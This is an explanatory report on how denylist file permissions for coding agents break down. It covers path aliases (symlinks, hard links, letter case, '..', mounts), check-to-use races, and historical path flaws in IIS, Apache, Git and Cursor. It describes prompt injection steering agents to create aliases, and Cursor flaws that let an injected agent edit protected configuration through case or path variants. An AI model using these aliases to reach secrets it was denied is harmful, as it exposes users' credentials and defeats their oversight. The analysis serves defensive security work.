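# Where denylist-based file permissions for coding agents break down

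## How file rules name files, and how one file comes to have many names

A coding agent is a language model that reads and changes a software project's source files and runs programs, usually on the developer's own computer and with the developer's access rights. That computer also holds files the agent should not open, especially those containing passwords and private keys. One common protection is a denylist, a set of rules that identify by name the files the agent must leave alone. But an operating system can reach one file under many names, so even when a rule is correctly written and in force, the agent can still open the file under a name the rule does not cover.

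### How an agent reaches a file

The model reads and writes files through tool calls because it has no direct access to the disk. A tool call is text that gives the name of a tool, such as Read, and its arguments, such as a file path. The harness, which is the program that runs the model, checks each call against the permission rules. If the rules permit a read, the harness opens the file and returns its contents to the model as text; otherwise, it returns a refusal. Writes work the same way, with the new contents as an additional argument.

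*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) surveys Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group. It relies on the harness to stop dangerous calls, because the model decides which calls to make. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code similarly says that Claude Code enforces permission rules, which are checks in code, while prompt instructions, such as a request to stay out of a file, affect only what the model tries to do.

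Developers who use Claude Code write the rules into a settings file. A small set might look like this:

```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Edit(/docs/**)"],
  "deny":  ["Read(.env)"]
}
```

The allow rule lets the agent edit anything under the project's docs directory without asking first (the two asterisks stand for any depth of subdirectories). The deny rule blocks reading any file named .env, at any depth below the directory where the rule applies. Ask rules make Claude Code stop for the user's approval. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

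A denylist blocks the agent from what it names and leaves everything else open, while an allowlist does the reverse. Claude Code mixes the two. It can read files without a prompt inside the workspace, the directory tree where the agent does its work, so the deny rules for those reads work purely as a denylist. In the standard mode, it asks the user to approve any edit that no allow rule covers. Cursor keeps comparable settings in a permissions file, and Codex separates what the agent can technically do from when it has to ask. The products differ in detail, but Plaskett found that a vulnerability in one agent often turned up in another because the developers had made similar design choices.

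### Paths, links and mounts

A path is a string that identifies a file by listing directory names and then the file's own name, separated by slashes. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) works through the path one name at a time, looking up each name in the directory it has reached so far.

An absolute path begins with a slash and is looked up from the root of the file tree. Any other path is relative and is looked up from the process's current directory, so the same relative path can lead two processes to different files. Every directory also has an entry "." for itself and an entry ".." for its parent, so an unlimited number of longer paths lead to any file.

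The file system identifies each file by a number rather than by any of these strings. The number belongs to the file's inode, the record the file system keeps of it. A directory entry links a name to that number, and an inode can have more than one name.

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same inode. According to the Linux man-pages' *link(2)*, the new name works exactly like the old one for every operation, and it is impossible to tell which was the original. Hard links cannot cross file systems or refer to directories.

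A symbolic link, or symlink, is a small file that holds another path. The Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* describes it as "a pointer to another name, and not to an underlying object", so it can cross file systems, point to a directory, or point to a path that doesn't exist. When a program opens a symlink, the kernel normally follows it and opens the final target. Linux follows up to 40 symlinks in a single path.

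Case folding means treating upper and lower case letters as the same when comparing names. Windows does this by default and Linux does not, according to Microsoft's *Adjust case sensitivity*. The default Mac disk format also ignores case, though it preserves the capitalization of names on disk, and users who want a case-sensitive disk have to choose a different format, according to Apple's *File system formats available in Disk Utility on Mac*. The operating system alone does not determine whether case matters. Administrators can make individual Windows directories case-sensitive, and a Windows disk accessed from Microsoft's Linux subsystem still ignores case by default.

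A mount point is a directory where another disk, network share or cloud drive appears. After the mount, the directory's path leads to the top of the new file system instead of to what was there before. Linux can also mount the same file system at several points, which gives every file on it several absolute paths.

The usual remedy for this variety is canonicalization, which means converting each path to one standard form before comparing it. The program makes the path absolute, works out the "." and ".." parts and follows the symlinks. The result is called the resolved path. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check a path first and canonicalize it afterwards. In MITRE's example, a program confirms that a path begins with the name of a permitted directory, and only later works out a ".." further along that takes the path outside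 that directory.

### One secret file and its names

Suppose a developer, Ana, keeps the code of a web shop in /home/ana/shop. At the top of that directory lies .env, a text file in which, by convention, developers store passwords and access keys. Her settings contain the deny rule above. Suppose also that her harness enforces the rule in the simplest possible way, by comparing the last part of the requested path, letter by letter, with ".env". (Claude Code does more than this. It also checks the file to which a symlink resolves.)

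An alias is another name for the same file. The last three names in the table come from *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), a paper on confining coding agents that an attacker already controls. The paper gives them as aliases that a rule protecting .env must also cover. The other names in the table follow from how paths and mounts work.

| Name in the request | Why it leads to the secret | Does the text comparison recognise it? | Path after canonicalization |
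|---|---|---|---|
| .env | The name in the rule | Yes | /home/ana/shop/.env |
| src/../.env | Goes into a subdirectory and back up | Yes, the last part is the same | /home/ana/shop/.env |
| /mnt/work/shop/.env | The same disk at a second mount point | Yes, if the rule applies outside the workspace | Unchanged |
| .ENV | The disk ignores case | No | /home/ana/shop/.env, if the routine returns the stored spelling |
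| config.txt | Symlink to .env | No | /home/ana/shop/.env |
| CHANGELOG.txt | Hard link to the same inode | No | /home/ana/shop/CHANGELOG.txt |

The comparison matches the file whichever directories the path goes through, but only because it ignores everything before the last slash. If Ana's rule had given the full path and the harness had compared it as plain text, the rule would also have missed the relative spellings and the path through the second mount point.

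Case variants are unusual among aliases because nobody has to create them. On a disk that ignores case, .ENV opens the secret file .env as soon as that file exists. On an ordinary Linux disk, the same request finds no file or a different one. So the same rule and checker can protect .env on one colleague's laptop but not on another's.

Canonicalization fixes two of the three misses. It resolves the symlink to its target, and on macOS, Commey notes, the system routine that resolves a path also returns the stored case, so .ENV becomes .env. It doesn't help with the hard link, because there is no pointer to follow and CHANGELOG.txt is already a resolved path. A checker can determine from the inode that the file has more than one name, but not what the other names are, and Commey concludes that name-based rules cannot be trusted for such a file.

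A path can also come to refer to a different file between the time the harness checks it and the time it opens it. Commey points out that canonicalizing the path once does not close this check-to-use gap, since any process that can change the directory tree in the meantime can replace a directory with a symlink. An agent can easily start such a process, because its ordinary tools include one for running programs.

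### Why the same mistake opens one list and closes the other

Every "No" in the table marks a request that the checker failed to connect with the file Ana had in mind. A denylist permits whatever it does not cover, so it lets the unrecognised alias through, which engineers call failing open. An allowlist would refuse the alias along with everything else it does not cover, which is called failing closed. If Ana had permitted reads only in src and docs, the checker would have refused the requests for .ENV, config.txt and CHANGELOG.txt at the top of the project, even if she knew nothing about hard links.

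An alias inside the permitted area can defeat that protection by leading out of it. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides on coding agents, gives the example of a permitted directory, /repo, containing a symlink, exports/latest, that points to a payroll directory elsewhere on the disk. A checker that reads only the string allows the path because it begins with /repo. The slides' remedy is to resolve the path first and then test whether the result is still under /repo, which works for symlinks and for "..". A hard link inside the permitted area would pass even that test, for the same reason that CHANGELOG.txt survived canonicalization, although it can only lead to a file on the same file system.

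Deny rules are also still needed alongside allowlists because Ana's secret is in the workspace. An allowlist that covers the whole workspace also covers .env, under every one of its names, and an agent that can see only two directories may be unable to do the job she wants done. The starter configuration in UT Austin's slides makes a typical compromise. It allows reading in general, then denies the directory with the user's login keys and any directory named secrets, so only a denylist keeps the agent from reading those files.

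Saltzer and Schroeder made the case for starting from permission in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper about computers that many users shared, such as airline reservation systems. One of the eight design principles in its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965.

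Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that in a large system, someone will always give some objects too little thought. If the mechanism works by granting permission, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, and a user who can't get at a needed file complains quickly. If it works by exclusion, a mistake tends to allow access, which may never come to light in normal use. In Ana's project, a directory missing from an allowlist would stop the agent in the middle of a task, and she would add it. An alias missing from her denylist produces no message. The agent reads config.txt, the shop runs, and Ana sees no sign that the rule has failed. Saltzer and Schroeder described only a tendency, and the symlink in /repo is an exception, where a scheme based on permission also fails open silently.

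MITRE's *CWE-184*, the catalogue entry for incomplete lists of forbidden inputs, similarly recommends using denylists of any kind only to detect suspicious activity, and relying on mechanisms that recognise good input for protection. Its observed cases include an AI agent platform whose denylist did not account for a superfluous "." step inside a path.

Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check of every access to every object. A harness with name-based rules can check every request for a file and still fall short of this, because it checks only strings, which the kernel resolves to objects afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A harness that approves a path and opens it a moment later does this on a small scale.

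"Every access" is also a problem, because an agent can open a file without using its Read tool. UT Austin's slides list a shell command that prints a private key among the things a Read deny rule cannot stop. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, the rule now covers common file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell, but not a search that sweeps a whole directory without naming the file, or a script that opens files itself. For those, Anthropic refers users to a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process and any processes it starts.

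Commey says people still write rules about names because names are what the model emits and what a human can read. A settings file full of inode numbers would be hard to review. Psychological acceptability, which is also on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, gives this choice some support, since people make errors when they have to translate what they want protected into a very different language.

### How an agent comes to use another name

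Sometimes a model uses a different name for a file by mistake. It may write the name in the wrong case, or give a relative path from a directory it is no longer in. Ordinary software does similar things; Microsoft warns that Windows applications quite often convert file names to all upper or all lower case.

The agent may also get around a rule unintentionally, by taking a different route to the same task. Suppose Ana asks it to find out why the shop cannot reach its database, and the shop's code loads its settings from config.txt. Opening config.txt is the obvious next step, and nothing about the name suggests a secret. A search across the whole project would turn up the same lines.

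A stranger may also have prepared the repository (the project directory with its recorded history). Developers routinely download other people's code and point an agent at it, so the aliases can be in place before the session begins. In Commey's threat model, the attacker may plant symlinks and hard links in the workspace in advance. The paper cites a disclosure in which six coding assistants wrote through a project file that was a symlink into the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs displayed the name of the link, so the human reviewer had the same problem as the checker.

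Finally, there is prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, to steer what the agent does. The planted text can direct the agent to create an alias, so the agent doesn't have to come across one by accident. Training and filtering make these attacks less likely to succeed, but according to Commey, adaptive attackers still get past these defences. The paper's design therefore assumes that an attacker already controls the agent.

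How good a deny rule has to be depends on whether its author is worried about mistakes, detours or attackers. Against mistakes and detours, it needs to cover the names that turn up in normal work, and a short list may do that well. An attacker, however, will look for a name the list lacks. UT Austin's slides call deny patterns for shell commands guardrails against accidents, and the instructor's own configuration is consistent with that view. It permits every shell command except about twenty well-known disasters, and otherwise relies on saving all work to a remote copy and reviewing each change. Those habits are a reasonable answer to deletion, since a remote copy can restore what the agent destroys, but they don't help once an attacker has read .env, when Ana can only replace the passwords.

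## Microsoft's web server in 2000 and 2001: relative paths checked before decoding

A web server, like a coding agent's harness, receives file names from an untrusted party and has to decide which files to open. Microsoft designed its server, IIS (Internet Information Server, later Services), to open only files in the web folders, the directories that hold a site's pages. In 2000 and 2001, Microsoft patched two flaws that let visitors reach files outside those folders with relative paths containing "..". IIS already refused such paths, but it checked for them before it had finished decoding the request.

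### From the request to the file

Some characters have a special meaning in a web address, so browsers send them as codes, such as %20 for a space. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates warnings about security flaws, pointed out that the same scheme can encode any character, including an ordinary dot. The same path can therefore be written in many ways, even before the file system interprets it.

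A harmless request for a price list shows the order in which a server should work:

| Step | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes the address as the browser sent it | /shop/old/../price%20list.html |
| Decode | Turns codes back into characters | /shop/old/../price list.html |
| Normalise | Works out "." and ".." | /shop/price list.html |
| Check | Compares the path with the rules | Inside the web folders, so permitted |
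| Open | Passes the path to the operating system | The price list |

A server that keeps to this order checks the same path that it opens. If any step after the check changes the path, the server has checked one string and the operating system opens another. This may happen even when the rule is sound. A search for ".." followed by a slash will correctly find nothing in a request where the slash appears only after decoding. A harness has the same ordering problem, but it mostly has to resolve relative parts and symbolic links rather than decode characters.

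### The two flaws in IIS

Microsoft announced the first flaw in *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (October 17, 2000). It rated the flaw critical and attributed it to a "canonicalization error" in IIS 4.0 and 5.0. The flaw is listed as CVE-2000-0884 in CVE, a public register of security flaws. A visitor could use a certain kind of malformed address to reach any file whose name and location they knew, if it was on the same drive as the web folders.

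Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* (2003) explains what was malformed. UTF-8, a standard way of storing text as bytes, gives each character one valid form, the shortest. Longer forms are possible but illegal, and a decoder that doesn't reject them reads them as the same character. IIS accepted an overlong form of the slash and decoded it after checking the path, so the check missed a slash that the file system later acted on.

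Microsoft's fix was to treat such an address as invalid. The fix had already been available for two months in an August 2000 patch for a different flaw, which could make IIS apply the wrong folder's permissions to a script. Microsoft learned only after releasing the patch that it also closed this much more serious hole. In November 2000, Microsoft found that a later patch for IIS 5.0 had reopened the hole, even on servers that had the original fix.

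Microsoft's *14 May 2001 Cumulative Patch for IIS* (2001) describes the second flaw (CAN-2001-0333), which affected the same two versions and also had a critical rating. When a visitor asked the server to run a program, IIS decoded the request, checked the result, and then unnecessarily decoded it again. Text that looked harmless after the first decoding could become a forbidden path after the second, and the visitor could run operating system commands from outside the web folders. The patch made IIS run its security checks only after every translation step.

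The second remedy, moving the check to the end, is more general than refusing one kind of malformed address. It handles any spelling that decoding can produce, including spellings nobody has thought of, as long as no translation step follows the check.

In principle, IIS had an allowlist, since it was supposed to serve only the web folders. But it kept visitors inside those folders by recognising illegal forms in the request, which is how a denylist works. An allowlist enforced this way lets through any illegal form it doesn't recognise.

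### What limited the damage, and the Nimda worm

Windows' own file permissions still applied to visitors who exploited the 2000 flaw. IIS handled anonymous visitors under a special account with few rights on the website itself, but that account also belonged to two general user groups that could run most operating system commands by default. Administrators who had removed the groups' rights, or who kept the web folders on a separate drive, were at much less risk.

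CERT/CC recommended that anyone who could not install the patch restrict file permissions and keep the web server's files on a separate drive. The permissions would confine IIS to the web server's files, and a relative path cannot cross from one drive to another. Neither measure depends on how a visitor spells a request, because Windows applies them when it looks up the actual file.

On September 18, 2001, CERT/CC warned in *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) of a program that was spreading by itself across Windows computers. Nimda travelled by email, through shared network folders and through infected websites. It also scanned for IIS servers with the 2000 flaw. CERT/CC's revised advisory (2001), dated a week later, also listed the double-decoding flaw and back doors left by earlier worms.

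By then the two patches were about thirteen and four months old, so Nimda is mainly evidence that many administrators had not installed them. It is also hard to tell how much of the worm's spread was due to the two path flaws, because it had many other routes open to it. Still, a worm tries a known bad spelling on every server it can reach, so a spelling that was once unusual soon becomes common in the requests a filter has to check.

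### "You will get it wrong"

Howard and LeBlanc warned, based on cases like these, that if you base a security decision on the name of a file, "you will get it wrong". Their chapter collects failures from different products. Napster, a music-swapping service under a court order to block certain songs, filtered them by title, and users got round the filter by misspelling the titles. AOL's parental controls failed to block a forbidden website if a child typed an extra dot after its name. SecureIIS, a product sold to protect IIS from attack, looked for forbidden words and for "..", but missed both when a visitor encoded the characters. The chapter also describes an early failure caused by mismatched letter case, in the Apache server on Macs.

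They traced many of the errors to one component passing a name to another without fully canonicalizing it first. They argued that in every case the error also arose because the program failed to match the request to a known pattern and then fell back on an insecure default. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against failing open in this way in 1975.

They preferred to leave the decision to the operating system, which attaches permissions to the file rather than to a spelling of its name. If a program must decide by name, they wanted it to define the valid names strictly and refuse all others. They also recommended canonicalizing names, but did not expect that to be enough.

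They admitted that the operating system could not express every distinction. For example, it had no permission for "run this script and send the visitor the result", which is neither reading the file nor running it in the ordinary sense. Similarly, ordinary file permissions in Ana's project do not distinguish between Ana opening .env and her agent opening it.

Howard and LeBlanc argued for listing good names rather than bad ones because a programmer knows what a correct request looks like, and correct requests are limited in number, while incorrect ones are practically unlimited. Their example was a site that lets users upload files but blocks programs by their file extension. The programmer adds a few forgotten script types to the list, then remembers that office documents can contain small programs too, and the list keeps growing in what they called a "never-ending battle". If the site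 instead accepts only a few types of text and image, the worst outcome is a user annoyed that some other type is missing.

The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but a list of good names can also contain mistakes. One of Howard and LeBlanc's own examples is a pattern meant to accept only short, plain file names. It also accepts the full path of a system file, because the programmer forgot to require that the pattern match the whole request. In August 2001, Microsoft described a real case in IIS 5.0, which had a table of system files that were allowed to run inside the server's own process. The table listed the files by relative as well as absolute paths, so any file with a matching name received the same treatment, which could give the file's owner extra privileges.

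### How MITRE classified the mistakes

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for the different mistakes in these cases. CWE-22 covers path traversal, the failure to keep a path inside a permitted directory. CWE-41 covers path equivalence, in which special characters produce several names for the same object. MITRE distinguishes the two by the attacker's goal. In traversal, the attacker alters the path to reach a different object from the one the program intended, whereas in equivalence, the attacker reaches the same object under a name the access rule does not cover.

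The entry on equivalence has fifteen more specific variants below it, several of which cover just a dot, space or slash in an unexpected place. Two of Ana's aliases, src/../.env and .ENV, are equivalent names in the ordinary sense. The IIS flaws allowed traversal, which the attacker concealed with an equivalent encoding of a character.

The other two relevant entries, both from July 2006, are CWE-180, on checking before canonicalizing, and CWE-184, on incomplete denylists. In CWE-180, MITRE advises programmers to decode before checking and never to decode the same input twice. It notes that a second decoding can defeat allowlists too, by introducing dangerous input after the check.

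In the second, MITRE remarks that developers may adopt a denylist as a quick fix instead of addressing the underlying cause. Its examples include a web server whose list of forbidden characters lacked the backslash, which Windows uses to separate directories. A more recent example is an interface for generating text with language models, whose list had the same gap, which let attackers delete any file on Windows.

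### Apache in 2021, and what repeated patching shows

In October 2021, a path traversal flaw, CVE-2021-41773, turned up in the Apache HTTP Server, which, like IIS, translates web addresses into files on disk. The flaw came from a change to path normalization in version 2.4.49, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2021-41773*. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, traced it to the mishandling of encoded traversal characters. Visitors could reach files outside the directories the administrator had mapped to the site and, on some configurations, run programs. Apache patched the flaw less than a month after introducing it, as Tenable's *CVE-2021-41773* notes, but attackers were already using it.

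Apache published its bulletin on October 4 and offered version 2.4.50 as the fix. It released 2.4.51 on October 7 because the first fix had been "deficient" (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2021). The second flaw, CVE-2021-42013, affected 2.4.50 and the version it replaced, and had the same consequences as the first. Apache rated both flaws critical (MITRE, *CVE-2021-41773*; MITRE, *CVE-2021-42013*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Apache Releases HTTP Server version 2.4.51 to Address Vulnerabilities Under Exploitation* (2021) that attackers had exploited both, and told organisations not to wait until after the holiday weekend to update.

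Steven Christey of MITRE had described this sort of sequence fifteen years earlier, in *Blacklist defenses as a breeding ground for vulnerability variants* (2006). The paper begins with an Oracle product whose denylist the researcher David Litchfield had defeated again after each revision. It then describes an invented product that tries to keep attackers from planting scripts in web pages. The vendor blocks the obvious form, then other spellings of it, then other places in the page where a script can go. After seven patches, the vendor permits only a short list of known elements. Christey concluded that developers who use denylists could be "henpecked by attack variants" until they have to switch to allowlists.

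One of the intermediate patches is a small allowlist that permits only ordinary web addresses in one field of an image tag. The next attack uses a different field. So even in Christey's example, an allowlist helps only if it covers every place a bad value could go.

The IIS flaws fit this pattern only loosely. The 2001 flaw was a new mistake in a different part of the processing, and Microsoft corrected the order of the steps instead of adding another spelling to a list. Apache fits better, because a variant got past its repair three days later. The evidence is also biased, because nobody publishes security bulletins about filters that keep working.

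When a patch adds one bad spelling to a filter, we know only that this spelling no longer works. MITRE similarly warns testers that if a denylist is incomplete, well-known manipulations may fail while minor variations succeed. A developer who tests a deny rule with the obvious path and sees a refusal has learned little about whether the rule blocks the file's other names.

Apache's usual configuration contains the setting "require all denied", which refuses every file on the disk unless the administrator has opened its directory. Apache applies this rule to the file's location on disk, after translating the address. According to cert.dk's *CVE-2021-42013*, the attack could succeed only on files not covered by this setting, and the same condition applied to the original flaw. Administrators who had kept the default were therefore protected against both flaws outside the directories they had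 opened, including the flaw that Apache's first patch did not fix.

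## Letter case and alternative spellings in Git and Cursor

Git, which records the history of a software project, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, checked a path and passed it unchanged to the operating system. The file system then matched it to a protected file with a slightly different name. IIS and Apache had instead failed because they changed a path after checking it.

### When a disk treats two spellings as one name

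A case-sensitive file system can hold both Foo.c and foo.c in the same directory, while a case-insensitive one can hold only one of them. *Unsafe at Any Copy* (Basu, Sampson and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes file systems that preserve case from those that don't. NTFS, the usual Windows format, and APFS, the current Mac format, keep the capitals the user typed, but FAT, an older format, does not.

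Since 2019, administrators have also been able to make individual directories case-insensitive on ext4, a common Linux filesystem. These directories can contain case-sensitive ones, so different parts of the same path may follow different case rules. Developers wanted the feature partly to run Windows software on Linux. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected that such features often cause "actual and very subtle security issues".

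Ignoring case is also harder when names contain more than English letters. File systems look up each character in a table, and their tables differ. In an example from Basu and colleagues, floß, FLOSS and floss all become the same name after case folding. The kelvin sign, a separate character that looks like a capital K, matches the letter k on NTFS and APFS but not on ZFS with its default settings. Turkish has a dotted i and a dotless i, each with its own capital, so the English pairing of i and I is wrong in Turkish. The blog post *case insensitive file systems* (2019) argues from this that no file system can fold case correctly for every language, and that a standard that ignores Turkish would be "Anglophone exceptionalism".

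Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, can represent é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. Unicode normalisation converts both to the same form, but not every file system applies it. Windows also has several other ways to spell file names.

| Variation | Where it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | Windows and Mac disks by default | Invoice.txt and INVOICE.TXT |
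| One character or two | Mac disks | é, or e plus an accent |
| Ignored characters | HFS+, the older Mac format | An invisible character inside the name |
| Short names | NTFS | A long name and an abbreviation such as INVOIC~1.TXT |
| Trailing dots and spaces | Windows | "invoice" and "invoice." |
| Data streams | NTFS | The name alone, or with a colon and a stream's label |

Short names date from when a file name could have only eight characters plus an extension. An NTFS file can hold several data streams, and a program chooses one by adding a label to the file name. The file's ordinary contents also have a label, so the name with that label opens the same data as the name without it.

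### Git's one forbidden name

Git keeps a project's history and settings in a directory called .git. Some of the files there are hooks, programs that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as after writing a new version of the project to disk. A project's author chooses its file names, so a malicious author could try to place a hook in .git that would run on the computer of anyone who cloned (downloaded a copy of) the project. To prevent this, Git refuses any project that supplies its own files for .git, which is in effect a denylist with a single entry.

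Until December 2014, Git recognised the .git entry only in lower case. Git's maintainer, Hamano (2014), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, explained that a user on a case-sensitive disk could record a settings file under .Git, and that Git would overwrite the real settings when it wrote the project to a case-insensitive disk. The flaw, CVE-2014-9390, affected Windows and Mac users. Averlon's *CVE-2014-9390* rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists two other spellings that had the same effect: a Windows short name and a name containing a character that HFS+ ignores.

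Two developers of Mercurial, a rival to Git, discovered the problem. Mercurial had it too, as did Apple's Xcode and three other implementations of Git. Because separate teams made the same mistake, it's hard to blame it on one careless programmer. The comparison would have worked on a developer's own case-sensitive disk.

Hamano released the fix on December 18, 2014, in version 2.2.1 and in updates to four older series. Git now refuses .git in any mixture of capitals on every system, including Linux, where .Git and .git are different names. The 2014 versions refused the HFS+ and NTFS spellings only on the systems they affect, but users on other systems could turn on the same protection with two settings, which Launchpad's changelog for the release lists as protectHFS and protectNTFS. Git's integrity check reports all these spellings on every platform, and server operators can configure it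 to reject uploads that contain them. Hamano urged companies that host projects on Linux to update too, since their servers could then protect Windows and Mac users who still had an old version of Git.

Git's developers deliberately blocked more names than they needed to, with little inconvenience to users. A Linux user can no longer commit a directory called .Git, but hardly anyone would want to. Refusing every name that might be mistaken for a listed one was practical because the list had only one entry, and it was an unusual name.

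GitHub's *Multiple Git vulnerabilities in 2.24 and older* (2019) lists five more Windows-specific flaws that could let a stranger's project run programs during a clone. One of them, CVE-2019-1352, could also affect users of other systems who had mounted an NTFS disk, and GitHub advised everyone to avoid cloning untrusted projects onto such disks. A rule that checks only the operating system can therefore miss alternative spellings that a mounted disk accepts.

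### Two permitted names that collide

A case flaw reported in 2024 got past the 2014 fix without using an alternative spelling of .git. A project can include other projects, called submodules, which a recursive clone also downloads. GitHub's *Securing Git* (2024) traces CVE-2024-32002 to a directory and a symbolic link whose names differed only in case. On a case-insensitive disk, only one of them could exist, and the confusion could make Git write a submodule's files into .git. Those files could include a hook, which ran before the clone finished, so the user could not inspect it first. Schindelin (2024) called the cause "case confusion" in *git*, the project's announcement to a security mailing list.

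The flaw affected Windows and macOS. GitHub rated it critical, and the US government's vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-32002*, lists matching ratings from NVD and GitHub that give it a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Git's developers fixed it on May 14, 2024, in seven versions from 2.39.4 to 2.45.1. The attack did not work if the user had turned off Git's support for symbolic links.

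A denylist would not have flagged either name, however carefully it compared them with .git, because the danger came from the two names together. To catch the collision, a program has to compare the names in a project with one another or check what is on the disk just before it writes. Git had a similar collision in 2021, CVE-2021-21300, which also involved a directory and a symbolic link.

Because submodules and hooks kept appearing in these reports, Git's developers added protections that did not depend on any particular name. Git became stricter about symbolic links and directories during a clone and about when it would run a hook, and it began to warn about links that point inside .git. One of these protections made cloning fail with an error for projects that used Git LFS, an extension for large files, and users had to fetch the large files separately afterwards.

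Programs that reimplement Git did not automatically get its fixes. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45571* (2026) reported that go-git, a version of Git for Go programmers, lacked path checks that Git had added years earlier. Some of the attacks worked only on Windows, some only on macOS, and some on every system. OSV's *CVE-2026-45571* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw as medium severity (5.4) and lists 5.19.1 and 6.0.0-alpha.4 as the fixed versions. According to comments in the repaired code, reproduced in Co-op Cloud's *chore(deps): update module github.com/go-git/go-git/v5 to v5.19.1*, go-git checks submodule names for both HFS+ and NTFS variants, whatever system it runs on. Dulwich, a Python version of Git, lacked the equivalent of the 2024 fix until version 1.2.5, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-52726*.

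On November 16, 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, listed another flaw in Git's recursive clones, in which a symbolic link could lead Git to run an attacker's hooks. Its description does not mention letter case. Better case folding would have removed one way of making Git mishandle a link but left others, so the 2024 flaw should not be treated as only a case problem.

### What copying tools do with colliding names

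A collision occurs when two files would end up with the same name. Basu and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary Linux tools copy files from a case-sensitive directory to a case-insensitive one, a task programmers rarely think of as a security decision.

Their test program created pairs of items whose names differed only in case. It used ordinary files, directories, symbolic links, hard links and a few kinds of special file, placed some pairs deeper in the directory tree, and tried both orders because tools copy in different orders. It detected collisions using the Linux audit log, which records each file's name, disk and inode number. If a tool created an item under one name and then used the same item under another, the names had collided. The program also counted cases where the second item replaced the first.

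These are the results for three of the seven pairings that Basu and colleagues reported:

| Tool | Two files | Two directories | A directory arriving at a link to a directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| tar | Deletes the first | Merges them | Overwrites |
| zip | Asks the user | Merges them | Crashes or hangs |
| cp, given the directory | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| cp, given a list of the contents | Overwrites the first | Merges them | Refuses |
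| rsync | Overwrites the first | Merges them | Follows the link |
| Dropbox | Renames one | Renames one | Renames one |

Only cp, the standard copying command, rejected all seven pairings, and only when the user gave it the whole directory. When it received a list of the directory's contents, it overwrote files. An overwritten file often kept its own name but had the second file's contents, so anyone checking the names afterwards would think the first file had been copied safely. Merging two directories could also replace one's access rights with the other's looser ones.

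To find out how much software relies on these tools, Basu and colleagues searched the scripts in 4,752 packages from an installation disk for Debian, a version of Linux. They counted 538 uses of cp with a directory and 25 with a list, 107 of tar, 69 of zip and 42 of rsync. The real numbers are higher because the search did not cover compiled programs. Cp with a directory, by far the most common form, refuses collisions, which is reassuring, but the count doesn't measure how many of these uses ever involve a case-insensitive disk.

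Their case study of dpkg, Debian's program for installing software, is closer to the coding agent problem. dpkg keeps a database of the files it has installed and uses it to stop a new package from overwriting another package's files. It compares names exactly, even on a case-insensitive disk, so a new package could replace a protected file there by using a name that differed only in capitalization. The same mismatch could replace a configuration file the administrator had customized, without the usual prompt.

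Basu and colleagues analysed 74,688 packages and found 12,237 file names that would collide on a case-insensitive disk. If dpkg refused every such name, it would reject a lot of legitimate software. Its maintainers instead changed the documentation to warn against using dpkg on case-insensitive disks. rsync's maintainers gave similar advice, but Basu and colleagues doubted it would work because so many individuals use rsync on their own computers.

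### Cursor's protected files

Cursor's agent can edit files without asking the user about each change, but a few files in a project control what Cursor will run. One of them, .cursor/mcp.json, lists helper programs that connect the agent to outside tools and data. Cursor therefore kept a list of sensitive files and asked for approval before the agent changed one. It did not ask about files that were not on the list, so if the list missed an alternative spelling of a sensitive file's path, the agent could use that spelling to edit the file without approval.

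Lakera, a security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the first flaw, found that Cursor checked only for exact matches to these names. When the agent asked to write to one of the files but capitalized its name differently, Cursor treated it as a new, unprotected file, while Windows or macOS opened the protected one. Adding an unnecessary "." component inside the path also bypassed the check. An attacker would first need a prompt injection, perhaps through a connected tool, to make the agent request the write. The altered file could then make Cursor run the attacker's program.

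Cursor published three advisories about this list through GitHub between October 3 and November 4, 2025. The severity scores in the table come from GitHub and NVD.

| Flaw | What it affected | Versions | Fix | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59944 | Letter case in the editor | Up to 1.6.23 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-61593 | Letter case in the command-line agent | Up to 1.7 | Written but unreleased on October 3 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
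| CVE-2025-64108 | NTFS spellings in the editor | Up to 1.7.44 | 2.0 | 8.8 | None |

GCVE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes both sets of ratings for the first flaw. GitHub rated the attack as difficult and assumed that the attacker needed some access and some action by the user, while NVD rated it as easy and assumed neither. NVD also calculates a score of 8.0, rather than 8.1, from GitHub's ratings. The second flaw had the same cause, but GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) shows that NVD assumed the attacker needed some action by the user.

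GitHub then rated the third attack as easy and requiring no user action, although it too depended on a prompt injection. The scores mostly reflect different views of how hard it is to steer an agent, so they are a poor guide to which spelling is most dangerous. CISA recorded no exploitation of any of the three in the days after publication.

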